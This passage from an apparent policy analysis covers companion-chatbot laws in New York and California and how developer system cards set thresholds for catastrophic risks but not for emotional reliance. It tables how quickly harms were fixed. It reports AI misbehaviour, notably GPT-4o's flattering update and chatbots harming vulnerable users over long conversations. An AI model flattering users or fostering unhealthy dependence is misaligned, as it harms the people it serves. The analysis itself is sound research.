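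Legislators have written rules for *companion chatbots*, systems that can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

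SB 243 is in some ways stricter than SB 53, which covers only catastrophes. Under SB 243, a single person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law also makes a suicide safeguard a condition of operating the product, which no developer's framework does.

The condition covers suicide and self-harm, but the law has no comparable rule for dependence. An operator could send the break reminder on time for years while its users lost touch with their friends. In July 2027, operators must start reporting to the state how often they refer users to crisis services, which will produce some useful public data about emergencies but very little about loneliness.

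### What the latest system cards measure

The system cards that developers publish with most major models show which results count towards a release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has seven groups of capability tests under its three Tracked Categories. OpenAI uses four of these groups to decide whether the models have reached a High or Critical threshold, and labels the other three informational.

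The tests of users' wellbeing have no such thresholds. OpenAI's September card for Astra covers six areas for users under 18, difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, and a mental-health test in which the model talks to simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from the following month, adds a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI writes that it wants the model's behaviour to meet its "safety bar", but gives no score that a model must reach on emotional reliance.

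Length is a crude sign of priority, since a simple test takes less space to explain than a complicated one, but the difference in the Astra card is large. OpenAI devotes about 50 pages to whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it, all before the chapter on catastrophic capabilities. The tests for users under 18 take up about two pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, follows a similar division. Anthropic concluded that the model could help make existing chemical or biological weapons but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for new ones, that it was far from replacing the company's own researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. In separate tests, it found that Opus 5.5 was about as good as its predecessor on mental health and child safety but worse in long conversations about surveillance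 and influence operations, and it released the model with those declines.

This table compares the areas with published thresholds to the tests that come closest to measuring gradual harm. The Google DeepMind entries are based on version 3.1 of its framework and the manipulation experiments on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Developer | Areas with a threshold | Tests closest to gradual harm | Threshold for those tests |
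|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Emotional reliance, self-harm, mental health | None |
| Anthropic | 3: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Mental health, child safety, election integrity, influence operations | None |
| Google DeepMind | 4: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Experiments on manipulation with real people | Yes for manipulation, though exploratory; none for overreliance |

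Since February 2026, Anthropic has used its thresholds mainly to decide which protections a model needs and what the company must explain in its Risk Reports, rather than as barriers.

Thresholds aren't always precise, either. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to plan work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model hadn't reached its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but describes such judgements as "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have changed the outcome.

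Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the same model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research, since METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by about 1.9 times. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models.

Developers already make important decisions about catastrophic risks using incomplete tests and a good deal of judgement, and they could do the same for emotional reliance. For example, a rule might require a company's leaders to explain in writing whenever a new model scores clearly worse than the last one. OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.1 under such a rule, but its leaders would have had to explain why the decline on mental health was acceptable.

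### How long the problems lasted

The usual argument for ranking some harms lower is that developers can fix them after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw a bad update for every user within a day or so. Fixing problems after release also avoids delaying a useful product over a fault that may turn out to be trivial.

The record partly supports this defence:

| Problem | Start | Correction | Time |
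|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April | 3 days |
| GPT-5's poor answers on reliance and mental health | Version of 15 August 2025 | New version on 3 October | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5.1's decline on mental health | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 in December | About a month |
| No standard test for emotional reliance at OpenAI | Company notes the risk in August 2024 | Test added in October 2025 | 14 months |
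| Open-ended chats with under-18s at Character.AI | First lawsuit over a death in October 2024 | Company ended them in November 2025 | 13 months |
| Missing parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens | Announced on 18 August 2026 | Still missing in the assessment of 7 October | Unresolved after 7 weeks |

OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update within days because users could see the flattery in a single reply and posted examples online. The problems that lasted longest either took many conversations to develop or were ones nobody routinely tested for. The seven-week figure for GPT-5 covers only one version. Earlier models may have had the same weakness for much longer, but OpenAI hadn't yet written the tests that would have shown it.

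The three-day fix also solved less than it seemed to, because withdrawing the flattering update returned ChatGPT to the previous version. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update came out, and his parents' complaint is about how ChatGPT behaved before the update.

Users' dependence on a chatbot can also make problems harder to correct. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. A developer that waits until millions of people are attached to a chatbot may hurt some of them and anger many more by removing it, whereas the same change before release would have upset nobody.

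Quick fixes thus work well for sudden, visible faults, but the defence needs them to work for the slowest and least visible harms too, because developers also leave those to this system. The time to repair such harms depends almost entirely on how soon somebody looks for them.

Developers could keep the advantages of acting after release by deciding beforehand what would make them act. OpenAI already estimates the weekly share of users who show heightened attachment. It could promise to change a model if that share rose from 0.15% to 0.20% after a launch, which would mean another 400,000 people a week among 800 million users. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and the company would have to check that the rise came from the model and not from a change in its users. But staff would know when to investigate without waiting for a lawsuit.
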